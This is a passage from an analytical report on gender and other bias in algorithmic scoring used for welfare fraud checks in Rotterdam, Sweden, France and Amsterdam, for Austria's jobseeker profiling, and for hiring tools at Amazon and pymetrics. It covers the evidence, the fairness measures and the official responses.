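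Gender can still change an individual's score by far more than the average. Ceelie entered her own details into a reconstruction of the system, which began with an average person's score of 0.35. When she reached gender, switching from male to female raised her score from a little above 0.4 to 0.51, about five times the average effect. Her final score was 0.64, which counted as high risk.

### What the tests could not establish

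The tests show that the model scored women higher than men with otherwise identical files, but not whether women were more likely to have committed fraud. Lighthouse Reports asked the city for data that would have shown whether investigators found more fraud in some groups, and the city declined. Without the results of the investigations, Lighthouse Reports could not check calibration or compare false positive rates.

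The pattern the model learned is suspect. About 50% of the people in the training data had an irregularity, compared with about 21% in a random sample of recipients, so the city had evidently found many of its training cases by methods that turned up more irregularities than random selection would. If those methods differed for women and men, they could have created a false gap between them, as in the earlier example with the tips. This explanation is plausible because Rotterdam ran themed checks on single men, but nobody outside the city knows how many women and men entered the data by each route.

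Age was the model's most important input, yet people under 27 made up almost 7% of recipients and only 0.4% of the training data, too few to support any pattern.

The high share of irregularities also affects the figures for the combined profiles. Scores were higher in the training data than among all recipients, so the journalists' threshold was too high. With a threshold closer to the real one, nearly 50% of the migrant-mother copies would have been flagged instead of 26%. Some of the invented people were also implausible, such as a pensioner with a small child, and a model's output for a combination absent from its training data may mean little. The journalists tested only the version used in 2020 and 2021. It shared 70% of its inputs with the version from 2017 and 2018, but the earlier model may have treated gender differently.

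The city and its critics disagreed about whether the model worked. According to internal documents, it was 50% more accurate than choosing people at random. If this refers to the share of checks that find something, the model would have found an irregularity in about 32 of every 100 people it picked, compared with 21 for a random draw, and about two-thirds of the people it picked would have done nothing wrong. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the city's performance chart for Lighthouse Reports, called the model "essentially random guessing". The city defended it in Gemeente Rotterdam's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage* (2023), which states that from 2018 to 2021, investigations prompted by the model ended in stopped or reclaimed benefits more often than random or themed ones did. Both descriptions can be roughly true of a weak model.

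### How the city responded

Rotterdam's code contained a script for detecting this kind of bias, which checked whether the high-risk group had too many people of one gender, age, district or relationship status. The handbook for data scientists did not mention it, and the city confirmed that it had never used the script. Annemarie de Rotte, the city's director of income, told the journalists that staff had run similar tests and had found some groups over- or underrepresented. The city removed some inputs and went on using the model. In 2021 the responsible alderman, Richard Moti, still insisted that there was "no bias in both the input and output".

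That April the city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, published *gekleurde technologie* (2021). The report concluded that the data used in the model made biased outcomes likely, and that the city had not checked whether its algorithms were better than the human methods they replaced. The city accepted all the report's recommendations. It stopped using the model later that year. When it saw Lighthouse Reports' results in 2023, it accepted the overall findings of bias and said its own tests had indicated the same.

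The city's executive objected to the word "fraud" in *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers* (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2023), a reply to questions from the city council. It argued that a re-examination is a periodic conversation in which staff mostly correct mistakes. It said that fraud investigations were separate, began with a concrete suspicion and never used the algorithm, so the model had not caused anyone to be wrongly branded a fraudster. But the city had earlier called the project "Analytics Uitkeringsfraude", or benefit fraud analytics, according to a ministerial answer to the Dutch lower house (Tweede Kamer, 2021). The distinction probably meant little to Ceelie, who was under investigation for five months over a birthday present.

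Meanwhile, the city had begun work on a replacement. The Gemeente Rotterdam assessment from January 2023 sets out a plan to address several of the old model's faults. Developers would train the new model only on people the city had picked at random, which would remove the distortion from tips and themes. They would leave out gender and any input whose correlation with gender or another protected characteristic was 0.3 or more. Before using the list of people selected, they would check that it matched the recipient population, so that if 40% of recipients were women, 40% of those on the list would be too.

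The correlation rule tested inputs one at a time, so it could miss their combined relationship with gender. Ten inputs that each had a correlation of 0.25 with gender, and none with one another, would all pass, but together they would account for more than 60% of the variation in gender. The final check on the list could catch a resulting disparity between women and men overall, but it would not reveal, for example, that the model selected too many mothers and too few women without children. The assessment is also wrong to claim that a model trained on random cases is "by definition" more effective than random selection, since a model trained on good data can still predict badly.

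The city never used the replacement. It told the council in September 2023 that it had paused development. According to its entry in the Dutch government's algorithm register, *Re-examining benefit recipients*, last changed in July 2024, development has stopped and the city has not used the old algorithm since early 2022. The city investigated whether it could rule out bias from inputs related to nationality or origin, such as language skills, and found that it currently could not. By 2023 it was choosing people for re-examination at random.

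The same entry states that the algorithm did not process information that could lead directly to discrimination, "such as nationality, age or health status". This is wrong for the model the journalists inspected, in which age was the most important input. The next study also lists inputs for medical exemptions and psychological problems.

### Could the list of inputs have revealed the bias?

Lighthouse Reports could test the model only after the city had used it for years. In *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) argue that the city could have identified the bias before scoring anyone, by comparing the categories it had chosen to record with the history of Dutch welfare.

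Welfare states long built their rules around a male breadwinner and his wife, and officials scrutinised the conduct of mothers who did not fit this pattern. In the 1970s, publicly funded Dutch research linked family life among people from Suriname and the Antilles with single motherhood and reliance on welfare. Later governments made benefits depend more on a person's efforts to find work. Van Schie and colleagues argue that these ideas about who deserves support survived in the categories Rotterdam gave its fraud model.

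In August 2021, Moti sent the council a list of the model's inputs. It gives each input's importance, a measure of how much the trained model relied on it, with the most important input set at 100.

| Input | Importance | Rank out of 315 | Removed in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 100.00 | 1 | No |
| Length of current relationship | 12.44 | 14 | No |
| Mother's age at birth of first child | 11.17 | 16 | No |
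| Number of children | 10.85 | 17 | No |
| Whether the person is a woman | 9.90 | 19 | Yes |
| Whether married to partner | 1.10 | 105 | No |

From the full list, they conclude that the city considered the person most at risk to be a woman with a migration background who became a mother young and has more children than average. They also object that hardly any of the inputs concern behaviour, and that several record good reasons for not working, such as illness.

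The list does support part of their argument. Anyone reading it in 2017 could have asked why the city needed a woman's age at first childbirth to check her benefits. Tamilla Abdul-Aliyeva of Amnesty International told the journalists that using such a variable to select people is discrimination even if it doesn't raise their scores. The list also shows why deleting the gender field in 2021 would have achieved little. The city kept an input defined by the age of "the mother", and if staff filled it in only for mothers, it identified them as women.

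But the list does not show who would get higher scores. The importance figures come from a trained model, so they did not exist before the city built one. They also have no direction, so the figure of 9.90 for gender would look the same if the model had scored men higher. Similarly, the 11.17 for age at first birth does not show that young mothers scored worse than older ones. A reader who knew that Rotterdam ran themed checks on single men might instead have predicted a bias against men. Van Schie and colleagues did their analysis after Lighthouse Reports had published who got higher scores.

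Predictions made from the inputs before the journalists ran the model are a fairer test, and the audit office made a correct one about language. In 2021, when the model had been in use for about four years, the office warned that inputs about literacy and fluency in Dutch could lead to discrimination. Two years later, Lighthouse Reports found that people with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to be flagged.

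In a separate review, the foundation Algorithm Audit asked a panel of experts and interested parties which of Rotterdam's inputs a city could acceptably use. El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues (2023) report in *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* that the panel rejected gender, number of children, postcode and low literacy but accepted age. The panel judged whether each kind of information was suitable in principle and deliberately left data quality aside. A city that followed its advice would have removed gender but could have kept age, the input with the largest effect, whose effect the model had learned from only 52 people under 27.

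The same inputs can also produce different results depending on how developers train the model. *The Mathematical Validation of AI* (Versluis, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, rebuilt a similar model from Lighthouse Reports' synthetic data and found that small changes to the inputs or to the weight given to particular cases could substantially alter the bias against profiles such as the single mother. The thesis had no data on real outcomes, so it cannot identify the best version. It does suggest that a city should examine its categories before building a model and run the two-copy test before using it, and Rotterdam had the data and code to do both in 2017.

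## Other benefit and job-centre systems

Rotterdam's list of inputs showed how heavily its model relied on gender, but not whether being a woman raised or lowered a person's score. Austria's public employment service, the AMS, published a formula that shows both. Outsiders have examined scoring systems in several other countries, usually with only part of the evidence. In Sweden they obtained the results of investigations but not the model, and in France they obtained the model's code but not the results.

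### Austria's formula for finding work

In October 2018 the AMS announced AMAS, a system to help its advisers decide which jobseekers to support. The system estimated each person's chance of finding work and sorted people into three groups. *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell*, by its developers Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter (2018), sets out the rules. People went into the high group if their estimated chance of getting at least 90 days of unsubsidised work in the next seven months was above 66%. They went into the low group if their estimated chance of getting at least 180 days in the next two years was below 25%. Everyone else went into the middle group.

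The AMS planned to concentrate its expensive training and job subsidies on the middle group. It expected people in the high group to find work anyway and believed such programmes did too little for people in the low group. It planned to send the low group to cheaper outside counselling.

The formula adds or subtracts a fixed number for each characteristic and converts the total, *t*, into a probability:

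chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−*t*))

The starting total of 0.10 is for an Austrian man under 30 who left school at the minimum age, works in services and lives in a district with a strong labour market. He has worked for most of the past four years without being unemployed. His chance is 52%. Being a woman subtracts 0.14, which lowers an otherwise identical woman's chance to 49%. Care duties subtract another 0.15, which lowers her chance to 45%. The system counted care duties only for women. The head of the AMS justified this by saying that care duties hardly affected men's job prospects in the data.

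A difference of a few percentage points matters only when it moves someone across a threshold. For example, three people aged 35 might each have completed an apprenticeship and been briefly unemployed in one of the past four years, but otherwise resemble the young man above.

| | Man | Woman | Woman with care duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting total | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Aged 30 to 49 | −0.13 | −0.13 | −0.13 |
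| Apprenticeship | +0.28 | +0.28 | +0.28 |
| Unemployed in one of the past four years | +0.65 | +0.65 | +0.65 |
| Woman | – | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| Care duties | – | – | −0.15 |
| Total | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Chance of work within seven months | 71% | 68% | 65% |

Past unemployment raises the estimate, probably because someone who has worked most of the time and been unemployed once has shown that they can find a new job. The man and the woman without care duties enter the high group. The woman with care duties falls just short of 66%, so unless her long-term chance is very poor, she enters the middle group, which the AMS wanted to help most. The deductions work in her favour here, but near the bottom of the scale, a similar deduction could move a woman from the middle group into the low group and deprive her of a training place.

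The published formula isn't enough to tell which of these happened more often, because it covers only the short-term estimate, at the start of a spell of unemployment, for people with complete employment records. A separate long-term model determined who entered the low group. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020) reports 96 models, covering two time horizons, four populations and twelve points during a spell of unemployment.

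### Whether an accurate prediction may cost a woman help

The AMS defended the use of gender by arguing that the model accurately captured the "harsh reality" of a labour market that already treats women worse, and that measuring this disadvantage was not discrimination. The table above partly supports this argument. If the developers had removed the deductions for gender and care and changed nothing else, the mother would have scored 71% and lost her priority for help.

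Allhutter and colleagues reply that the prediction can help cause the outcome it predicts. People from disadvantaged groups are more likely to be placed in the low group, where they get less support and so find fewer jobs. The AMS then updates the model with those results, which lowers the scores of similar people in the future. The AMS initially cited a policy of equal funding for women and men as a safeguard, but that policy has since ended. Allhutter and colleagues also acknowledge that advisers could depart from the system's recommendation, which would weaken this feedback effect.

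The value of a training course depends on how much it raises a woman's chance of finding work, whereas both sides were arguing about the chance itself. Suppose a course raises the share of people in work from 50% to 55% in the middle group and from 10% to 18% in the low group. The course does more for the low group, even though graduates from the middle group are three times as likely to have a job. Even with a perfectly accurate forecast of who will find work, an agency that favoured the middle group would be spending the money on people who benefit less.

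In *Die Eignung des AMS-Profiling als Instrument für einen effektiveren Einsatz arbeitsmarktpolitischer Maßnahmen*, Eppel, Huemer and colleagues (2022), economists at the Austrian Institute of Economic Research, tested whether this was happening. They reconstructed how AMAS would have grouped people who were unemployed between 2014 and 2017, then compared people who received one of four kinds of support with similar people who did not, following them for up to five years. Hiring subsidies and temporary jobs in non-profit projects raised employment more in the low group than in the middle group. Training by outside providers raised employment by more percentage points in the middle group, but the increase relative to how people would have done without it was larger in the low group. Grants for course fees raised employment by about the same number of percentage points in both groups.

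The Vienna Chamber of Labour and the Austrian trade union federation, which both represent workers, paid for this study. Its findings undermine the AMS's plan whether or not using gender is acceptable. If a woman in the low group would benefit from a subsidised job as much as someone in the middle group, her poor prospects are no reason to refuse her one.

### Testing the Austrian model on young jobseekers

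Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, were the first to test the model's errors by gender. They applied the version for young adults to data on 678 jobseekers under 25 in Vienna, keeping 30% of the files for testing. The model placed women in the high group more often than men by 19 percentage points, but women found work more often by only 9 points. Few of the model's critics had predicted this result.

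Among people who did not find enough work, the share whom the model had wrongly placed in the high group was also 19 percentage points higher for women. The AMS gave the high group less support, so these women risked losing help because the model overestimated their job prospects. The usual complaint about the −0.14 coefficient is that it underestimates women's prospects. Both can be true because the version for young adults has its own coefficients.

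The sample is too small to support a precise estimate. The published figures imply that the model put only about 20 of roughly 200 test cases in the high group, and that about two of those were men. Half of the people in that group did not find enough work, so the model was also unreliable. According to Allhutter and colleagues, the AMS had said that jobseekers under 25 would get full support whatever their group, in which case the errors would have had little effect on these women.

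### The Austrian court case

Austria's data protection authority banned the system in August 2020, a few months before its planned national launch, because it found that the AMS had no adequate legal basis for this kind of profiling. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) describes the court rulings that followed. The Federal Administrative Court sided with the AMS in December 2020. The authority took the case to a higher court, which overturned that judgment and ordered a new review. On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court sided with the AMS again and annulled the ban.

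The court relied on the fact that advisers interviewed each jobseeker before making an assessment and could correct the system's value when they disagreed with it. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* reports the court's finding that the advisers remained responsible for the assessment. The judgment therefore concerns who made the decision under data protection law and does not settle whether the AMS could lawfully subtract points from women.

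The tool no longer exists, although Eurofound writes that the ruling supports its continued use. The ban had also covered storing the data, so the AMS deleted everything in autumn 2020, including development work worth about €2.5 million. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that AMS head Johannes Kopf said after the ruling that the AMS would not revive the project.

### Sweden's checks on parents of sick children

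Sweden's Social Insurance Agency pays parents who take time off work to care for a sick child. In 2013 it introduced a trained model that gave applicants a risk score, and a high enough score automatically led to an investigation. The agency has never disclosed the inputs, so nobody outside it knows whether they included gender.

For three years the agency refused almost every request from Lighthouse Reports. The journalists then found a 2018 report on the model by the ISF, the inspectorate that supervises the agency, and the ISF gave them the data behind it. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* describes the analysis they did with the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet. The data cover 6,129 people whom the agency investigated in 2017. The model chose 5,082 of them, and the agency picked the other 1,047 at random. The data show whether investigators found a mistake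 in each person's application.

The random sample provides the evidence that was missing in Rotterdam. Women in the sample did not make more mistakes than men, but the model selected women at more than 1.5 times the rate of men. Among people who had made no mistake, it flagged women at more than 1.7 times the rate of men. Among people who had made mistakes, it missed men more often than women.

These ratios compare small rates, and a Swedish mother was still very unlikely to face an investigation prompted by the model. About 978,000 people applied that year and the model selected roughly five in every thousand, which works out to about six in every thousand women and four in every thousand men. Women made up about 56% of applicants and, on these figures, about two-thirds of the people selected.

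The Swedish agency could have reported a much smaller gap between men and women by measuring the share of flagged people who had actually made a mistake, which was only 1.08 times as high for men as for women. A difference in how often men and women make mistakes can justify such a discrepancy between measures, but in the Swedish data the two rates were about equal.

Investigators found mistakes slightly less often among the women the model flagged than among the men, which suggests that those women did not pose a greater risk. The model could still be defended, because it flagged only the most extreme half a percent of applicants, and a group with an ordinary average error rate can have more people at the extreme. A random sample of 1,047 applicants would contain only about five people from that range, too few to check whether this was true of women.

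The agency's fraud estimate for this benefit also depends on how it defined fraud. In the random sample it used, 20.2% of applications included at least one day paid in error. The agency counted every application with two or more such days as fraud, although its staff had not established that anyone meant to deceive. A parent can easily reach two days by confusing two dates when a child has been ill on and off for a week. The rule classed nearly a quarter of the applications with errors as fraudulent, whereas a threshold of four days would have classed just over 6% that way.

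### How Swedish officials judged the model

The ISF had already concluded in 2018 that the model "in its current design does not pass for equal treatment". It compared each group's share of the mistakes found in randomly selected cases with that group's share of the mistakes found in cases the model selected. The agency rejected the conclusion and questioned whether this comparison was an accepted test.

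The agency then designed its own procedure. A group's share of the people selected by the model had to be between half and double its share of the random sample, and within 30 percentage points of it. Men made up 44% of the random sample, so their share of those selected could fall to 22%, or about three and a half women for every man, without failing this test. If a group failed, the agency compared the group's share of the people selected with its share of the mistakes the model found, and allowed a difference of up to 10 points. Lighthouse Reports ran the 2017 data through the procedure, and the model passed.

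The agency did not dispute the journalists' analysis. It argued that selection was no disadvantage, because a human investigator always made the final decision, and that the model was more accurate than choosing people at random. Even if both claims are true, they do not explain why women should face more of the investigations. Selection also did disadvantage some people. Amnesty International USA reports complaints from wrongly flagged people about delays and legal hurdles in getting their benefits.

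Sweden's data protection authority opened an inspection in June 2025. The agency took the model out of use during the inspection, and the authority closed the case in November because the risk had ended. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model* reports that the agency said it had stopped to assess the model against new European rules. It had no plans to resume, because employers now send it absence records to check claims against. The authority made no finding on whether the model had discriminated, so the ISF's report remains the only official judgement on that.

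### France's scores for families

The French family benefits agency, CNAF, works on a much larger scale. *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), by the French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, reports that each month the system analyses data on more than 32 million people and calculates over 13 million scores. Agency staff use the scores to choose whom to check. Having a low income, being unemployed, and receiving minimum income or disability benefits all raise the score.

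Being a single parent also raises a person's risk score, at least in the versions that outsiders have seen. La Quadrature du Net obtained source code for several versions in 2023. An entry in the AI Incident Database describes a 2014 version that gave higher scores to single parents, especially those who had recently divorced. Most single parents are women, as Amnesty International's *France* (2024) points out, so a rule that doesn't refer to gender can still affect mainly mothers.

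Suppose, for example, that 400 of every 1,000 women receiving benefits are single parents, compared with 100 of every 1,000 men. If the agency checks 10% of single parents and 5% of everyone else, it will check 70 of the 1,000 women and 55 of the 1,000 men. The model would still pass the two-copy test from Rotterdam, because it does not use gender. The gap between women and men also understates the effect on single mothers, who are checked at twice the rate of mothers with partners.

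The rule may have a legitimate basis, since a parent who separates has more changes to report and may make more mistakes. If so, the dispute would be about whether an agency may target people for having complicated lives. The source code cannot show whether these parents do make more mistakes. Lighthouse Reports, which also obtained a working French model, never got the results of the investigations.

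CNAF confirmed to the journalists that it had never audited the model for bias, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. It may have looked into the matter since then. The campaigners say in a statement published by the trade union federation Solidaires that an internal CNAF study from 2025 acknowledged discriminatory effects.

In October 2024, fifteen organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to stop the scoring. CNAF had not answered their earlier request to withdraw the system, and French law treats that silence as a refusal. Their complaint, which Amnesty International (2024) published in English, alleges that the system has no legal basis, uses personal data disproportionately to its purpose, and discriminates. Ten more organisations joined in January 2026. They want the court to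 refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice, whose answer would apply across Europe. Syndicat des avocats de France's *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026) said in January that the plaintiffs expected a public hearing in the spring.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried to prevent these problems before using its model. The city wanted to investigate fewer welfare applicants, find more real problems among those it investigated, and treat vulnerable groups fairly. Its system, Smart Check, would take over from staff in deciding which new applications to pass to an investigator.

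The model used 15 inputs, none of which recorded gender or nationality. The developers chose an explainable boosting machine, which adds up separate contributions from the inputs so that staff can see what raised a score. Any application with a score above 0.56 went to an investigator. The developers trained the model on files from past investigations. More than half of those files were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas staff using the existing manual process flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with. The city admitted that the label depended on subjective judgement.

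The developers knew that fairness measures can conflict, so they chose one in advance. They wanted the same share of each group to suffer a needless investigation:

false positive share = people wrongly flagged / everyone in the group

The city's measure differs from the false positive rate, which divides by only the number of people who don't warrant investigation. The city preferred its measure because it shows how much needless investigations burden each group as a whole.

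The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the cases it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged 17.7% of applicants without Dutch nationality and 13.7% of Dutch applicants. It wrongly flagged applicants with non-Western nationalities at almost twice the rate of those with Western nationalities. But 40% of its flags on Dutch applicants were wrong, compared with 33% of its flags on other applicants, so by that measure it treated Dutch applicants worse.

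To correct the first kind of gap, the developers reweighted the training files, making some count more than others. Suppose the data contain 100 applicants with a Western nationality, 40 of them labelled "investigation worthy", and 100 with a non-Western nationality, 60 of them labelled that way. If nationality and the label were unrelated, each group would have 50 labelled files. A standard method, which Achterhold and colleagues also tried on the Austrian data, weights each file by the expected number divided by the observed number. Each labelled Western file then counts as 50/40, or 1.25 files, and each labelled non-Western file as 50/60, or 0.83. For files without the label, the two weights are swapped. After weighting, both groups have a labelling rate of 50%, so the model is less likely to treat inputs associated with nationality as warning signs. Amsterdam adjusted its weights in the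 same directions.

On the test data, the reweighting made the shares of Western and non-Western applicants wrongly flagged almost equal. The developers did not try to correct gaps by gender or parenthood. Full-time parents who had nothing to investigate were already more likely than other people to be flagged, and the reweighting widened that gap.

### What happened in the pilot

From June to August 2023, Amsterdam used the reweighted model on every new application, and this time the flagged applications were actually investigated. The city wrote in its public register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost every sensitive characteristic. According to the Pulitzer Center, Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, believed the early results vindicated the approach.

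The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than people without Dutch nationality. In most of the comparisons, the group that had fared better under the original model now fared worse. Investigations increased, although the city had wanted fewer, and investigators were barely more likely to find a problem than before. The city shelved the project in late November 2023.

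Lighthouse Reports attributes part of this to the training data, where files that warranted an investigation were far more common than among ordinary applicants. As a result, the scores ran too high and too many people scored above the 0.56 threshold. The city could have fixed that by raising the threshold, but the threshold doesn't explain why the errors moved from one group to another. Reweighting by nationality may have changed how the model used inputs related to gender, or the applicants that summer may have differed from the earlier ones. The published results aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations. They also come from the city, which ran the tests for the journalists and could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier figures.

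When the city measured its manual process for comparison, women were more likely than men to face a needless investigation, as they were under the model. During the pilot the model replaced the manual process completely, so nobody could compare the two on the same applications. It is therefore unclear whether women were better off once the city abandoned the model and returned the decisions to caseworkers.

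### Two older Dutch systems and one in Britain

The best-known Dutch case concerned childcare benefits, and its main disparity was by nationality rather than gender. The authorities used a tool that estimated how likely each recipient was to commit fraud, and it disproportionately marked parents without Dutch nationality as high risk. OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?* reports that the overwhelming majority of the victims came from immigrant backgrounds, that couples separated, and that some parents took their own lives.

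More than a hundred Dutch municipalities also used a much simpler tool, the *fraudescorekaart*, or fraud scorecard. This spreadsheet and script calculated a fraud risk from facts such as whether a person had worked as a taxi driver, lived in a poor neighbourhood or had little education. Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* found that no outside body had validated its calculations. The scorecard's national use ended in 2020, but some municipalities kept using the same calculations in another program. Four of them promised to stop when journalists contacted them. The investigation gives no scores by gender.

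In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions uses a trained model to help decide which claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, to investigate for fraud. In February 2024 it carried out an internal fairness analysis, which the Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained through a freedom-of-information request. Computer Weekly reports that the department found statistically significant disparities in whom the model referred and in what happened afterwards for every protected characteristic it analysed, including age, disability, marital status and nationality. The article gives no figure for women and men and does not state the size of any gap. The disparity by marital status could particularly affect women if, as in France, it reflects how the model treats single parents.

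### Where gender was not the largest gap

In most of these systems, other characteristics mattered more than gender. The Austrian formula subtracts 0.14 for being a woman, but it subtracts 0.70 for being 50 or older, 0.67 for a health impairment and up to 0.83 for living in a district with a weak labour market. Even a woman with care duties loses less than half as much as a man aged 50 or older. In a document published by the digital rights group epicenter.works, the AMS said that employment history had the strongest influence. In Sweden, the model was 1.5 times as likely to select women as men, but 3.3 times as likely to select people without a degree as people with one, and almost three times as likely to select people with below-median incomes as people with higher incomes. For people with a foreign background, the ratio was nearly 2.5. Age also had a stronger effect than gender in Rotterdam's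 model.

A smaller gap by gender can still affect more people, since women are a much larger group than recent migrants or people with health problems. The gaps also overlap. Employment history and income may carry the effects of years spent raising children, so the −0.14 in Austria measures only what remains after the formula has lowered a mother's score for working too few days. If Swedish mothers earn less than fathers, some of the gap between women and men may be due to income. The ISF supplied separate tables for gender, income and background, with no way to link them, so Lighthouse Reports could not test this or find out whether women with a foreign background fared worse than women overall or people with a foreign background overall. The agency's own procedure would also miss such a difference because it tests one characteristic at a time.

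The agencies were in a much better position to answer such questions because they held the individual files, and the Swedish agency also had a random sample. Yet the Swedish agency refused to publish its later fairness results, saying that they would help people cheat. It never explained how knowing the error rates for women and men would help anyone cheat. Amsterdam calculated error rates by group and handed them over without releasing anyone's personal file.

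Officials in Austria and Sweden both answered complaints about the scores by saying that a person made the final decision. The argument is stronger in Austria, where an adviser met the jobseeker first and could change the result. In Sweden, the investigator got involved only after the model had selected someone. The investigator could clear a mother who had done nothing wrong, but could not spare her the investigation or pick out a father the model had missed.

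## Hiring tools and job advertising in real use

Journalists obtained several welfare models through freedom-of-information requests. Private employers don't have to answer such requests, so outsiders studying hiring have relied on insiders willing to talk, one company that opened its records, and experiments. The quality of the evidence varies greatly, and the most famous case rests on some of the weakest.

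### Amazon's résumé ranker

In 2014 Amazon began building software to review résumés and find promising recruits. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported for Reuters that the software had learned to favor men.

A team in Edinburgh, which grew to about a dozen people, built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location. The team used résumés sent to Amazon over ten years to train each model to recognise about 50,000 terms that appeared in them. The software gave candidates between one and five stars. One insider said managers wanted to put in 100 résumés, get back the top five and hire those people.

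By 2015 Amazon had realised that its ratings for software developers and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates from two women's colleges. They gave little weight to skills that most applicants shared, such as the ability to write in various programming languages, but favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the models to treat these terms neutrally, but the insiders said the models could still use other proxies for gender.

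Dastin attributes the bias to the fact that most of the old résumés came from men, but that alone would not bias a model trained to predict who was hired. Suppose 900 men and 100 women applied, and recruiters hired 10% of each group. The word "women's" on a résumé would then not help predict whether a person was hired. If recruiters had hired only 5 of the 100 women, the word would be associated with a lower chance of being hired. The models could also have penalised women, even if Amazon's recruiters had always been fair, if the developers had trained them to favour applicants who resembled past candidates, most of whom were men. Dastin does not report which label the models were trained on, so outsiders can't tell which of these happened.

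The insiders said that recruiters looked at the software's recommendations when searching for new hires but never relied on them alone. Amazon said that the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates". It did not elaborate, nor did it dispute that recruiters had looked at the recommendations. Both accounts can be true if recruiters used the recommendations to find people and then assessed them by other means. Any harm would then have fallen on women whom recruiters never contacted, who would have had no reason to suspect that software was involved.

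Almost every detail of this story comes from five people who spoke anonymously. Amazon declined to discuss the tool's technical problems, and the article contains no test results. The article is good evidence that the developers found a bias against women, but it does not establish by how many stars the word "women's" lowered an applicant's rating, or whether any woman was turned down for a job because of it.

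According to the insiders in the article, Amazon's models also often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs and returned results almost at random. Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017 because executives had lost hope for the project. The article therefore gives little support to the popular story that Amazon abandoned a working tool because it was sexist. Amazon kept a much reduced version for chores such as removing duplicate profiles, and one insider said that a new team in Edinburgh would try again with a focus on diversity.

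### Four million applications scored by one company

Much better evidence comes from pymetrics, a company that sold employers online games for assessing applicants. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed the company's records from December 2018 to December 2022, which cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The company could remove confidential information from the paper but could not veto it.

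Applicants played 12 or 16 games designed to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and trust. To build a model for a client, pymetrics took the game results of at least 50 people who already did the job and trained the model to distinguish them from random profiles in its database. The model then gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5. On average, 58% of applications passed. Employers decided what to do next, but Bommasani and colleagues think applicants without a recommendation were very likely to be rejected, because each position attracted about 2,400 applications.

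This method carries a risk similar to Amazon's. If 45 of an employer's 50 best engineers are men, and men and women tend to play the games differently, the model may learn to favour a typically male way of playing.

To look for such effects, Bommasani and colleagues calculated impact ratios for each position separately. They counted a position as having an adverse impact on a group if it met two conditions. The group's impact ratio had to be below 0.8, and the gap had to be too large to put down to chance. For women and men, the second condition uses the statistic

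*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two recommendation rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of women and men, and *p* is the rate for everyone together. A gap counts if *z* is at least 1.96 in size. Because they tested hundreds of positions, and some would cross this line by luck, the researchers then applied a stricter threshold.

The number of applicants strongly affects whether a gap in recommendation rates is statistically significant. Suppose a model recommends 45% of women and 60% of men, an impact ratio of 0.75. This gap is significant with 300 women and 300 men (|*z*| ≈ 3.7) but not with 30 of each (|*z*| ≈ 1.2).

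| Group | Recommended, all positions together | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 55.1% | 17 (1.8%) | 0.6% |
| Men | 55.7% | 1 (0.1%) | 0.02% |
| Black applicants | 52.5% | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian applicants | 53.3% | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic applicants | 56.8% | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White applicants | 58.3% | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

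Overall, the models recommended women and men at almost the same rate. Adverse impact on women was more common than on men, but it affected fewer than one in fifty of the positions tested and about 4,800 applications. If the models had recommended women at the same rate as men for those positions, about 1,200 more of the women's applications would have passed. The corresponding figure for Black applicants was about 11,500, although the data contain far fewer Black applicants than women.

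Gender also made little difference within most racial groups. The models recommended 58.2% of white women and 58.3% of white men, and 53.0% of Black women and 52.0% of Black men. The largest gap was among Asian applicants, at 51.9% for women and 54.1% for men. But these overall rates don't show that about 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with an adverse impact on Black women, while 35% of Black men's went to positions with an adverse impact on Black men.

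### How pooled figures hide gaps

Earlier research by pymetrics pooled all its clients' positions and found no gap large enough to prompt scrutiny under US rules. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled the data. The lowest racial recommendation rate in the table, 52.5%, is 90% of the highest. Gaps that large appeared only when they examined each position separately, which is how US guidelines apply the four-fifths rule.

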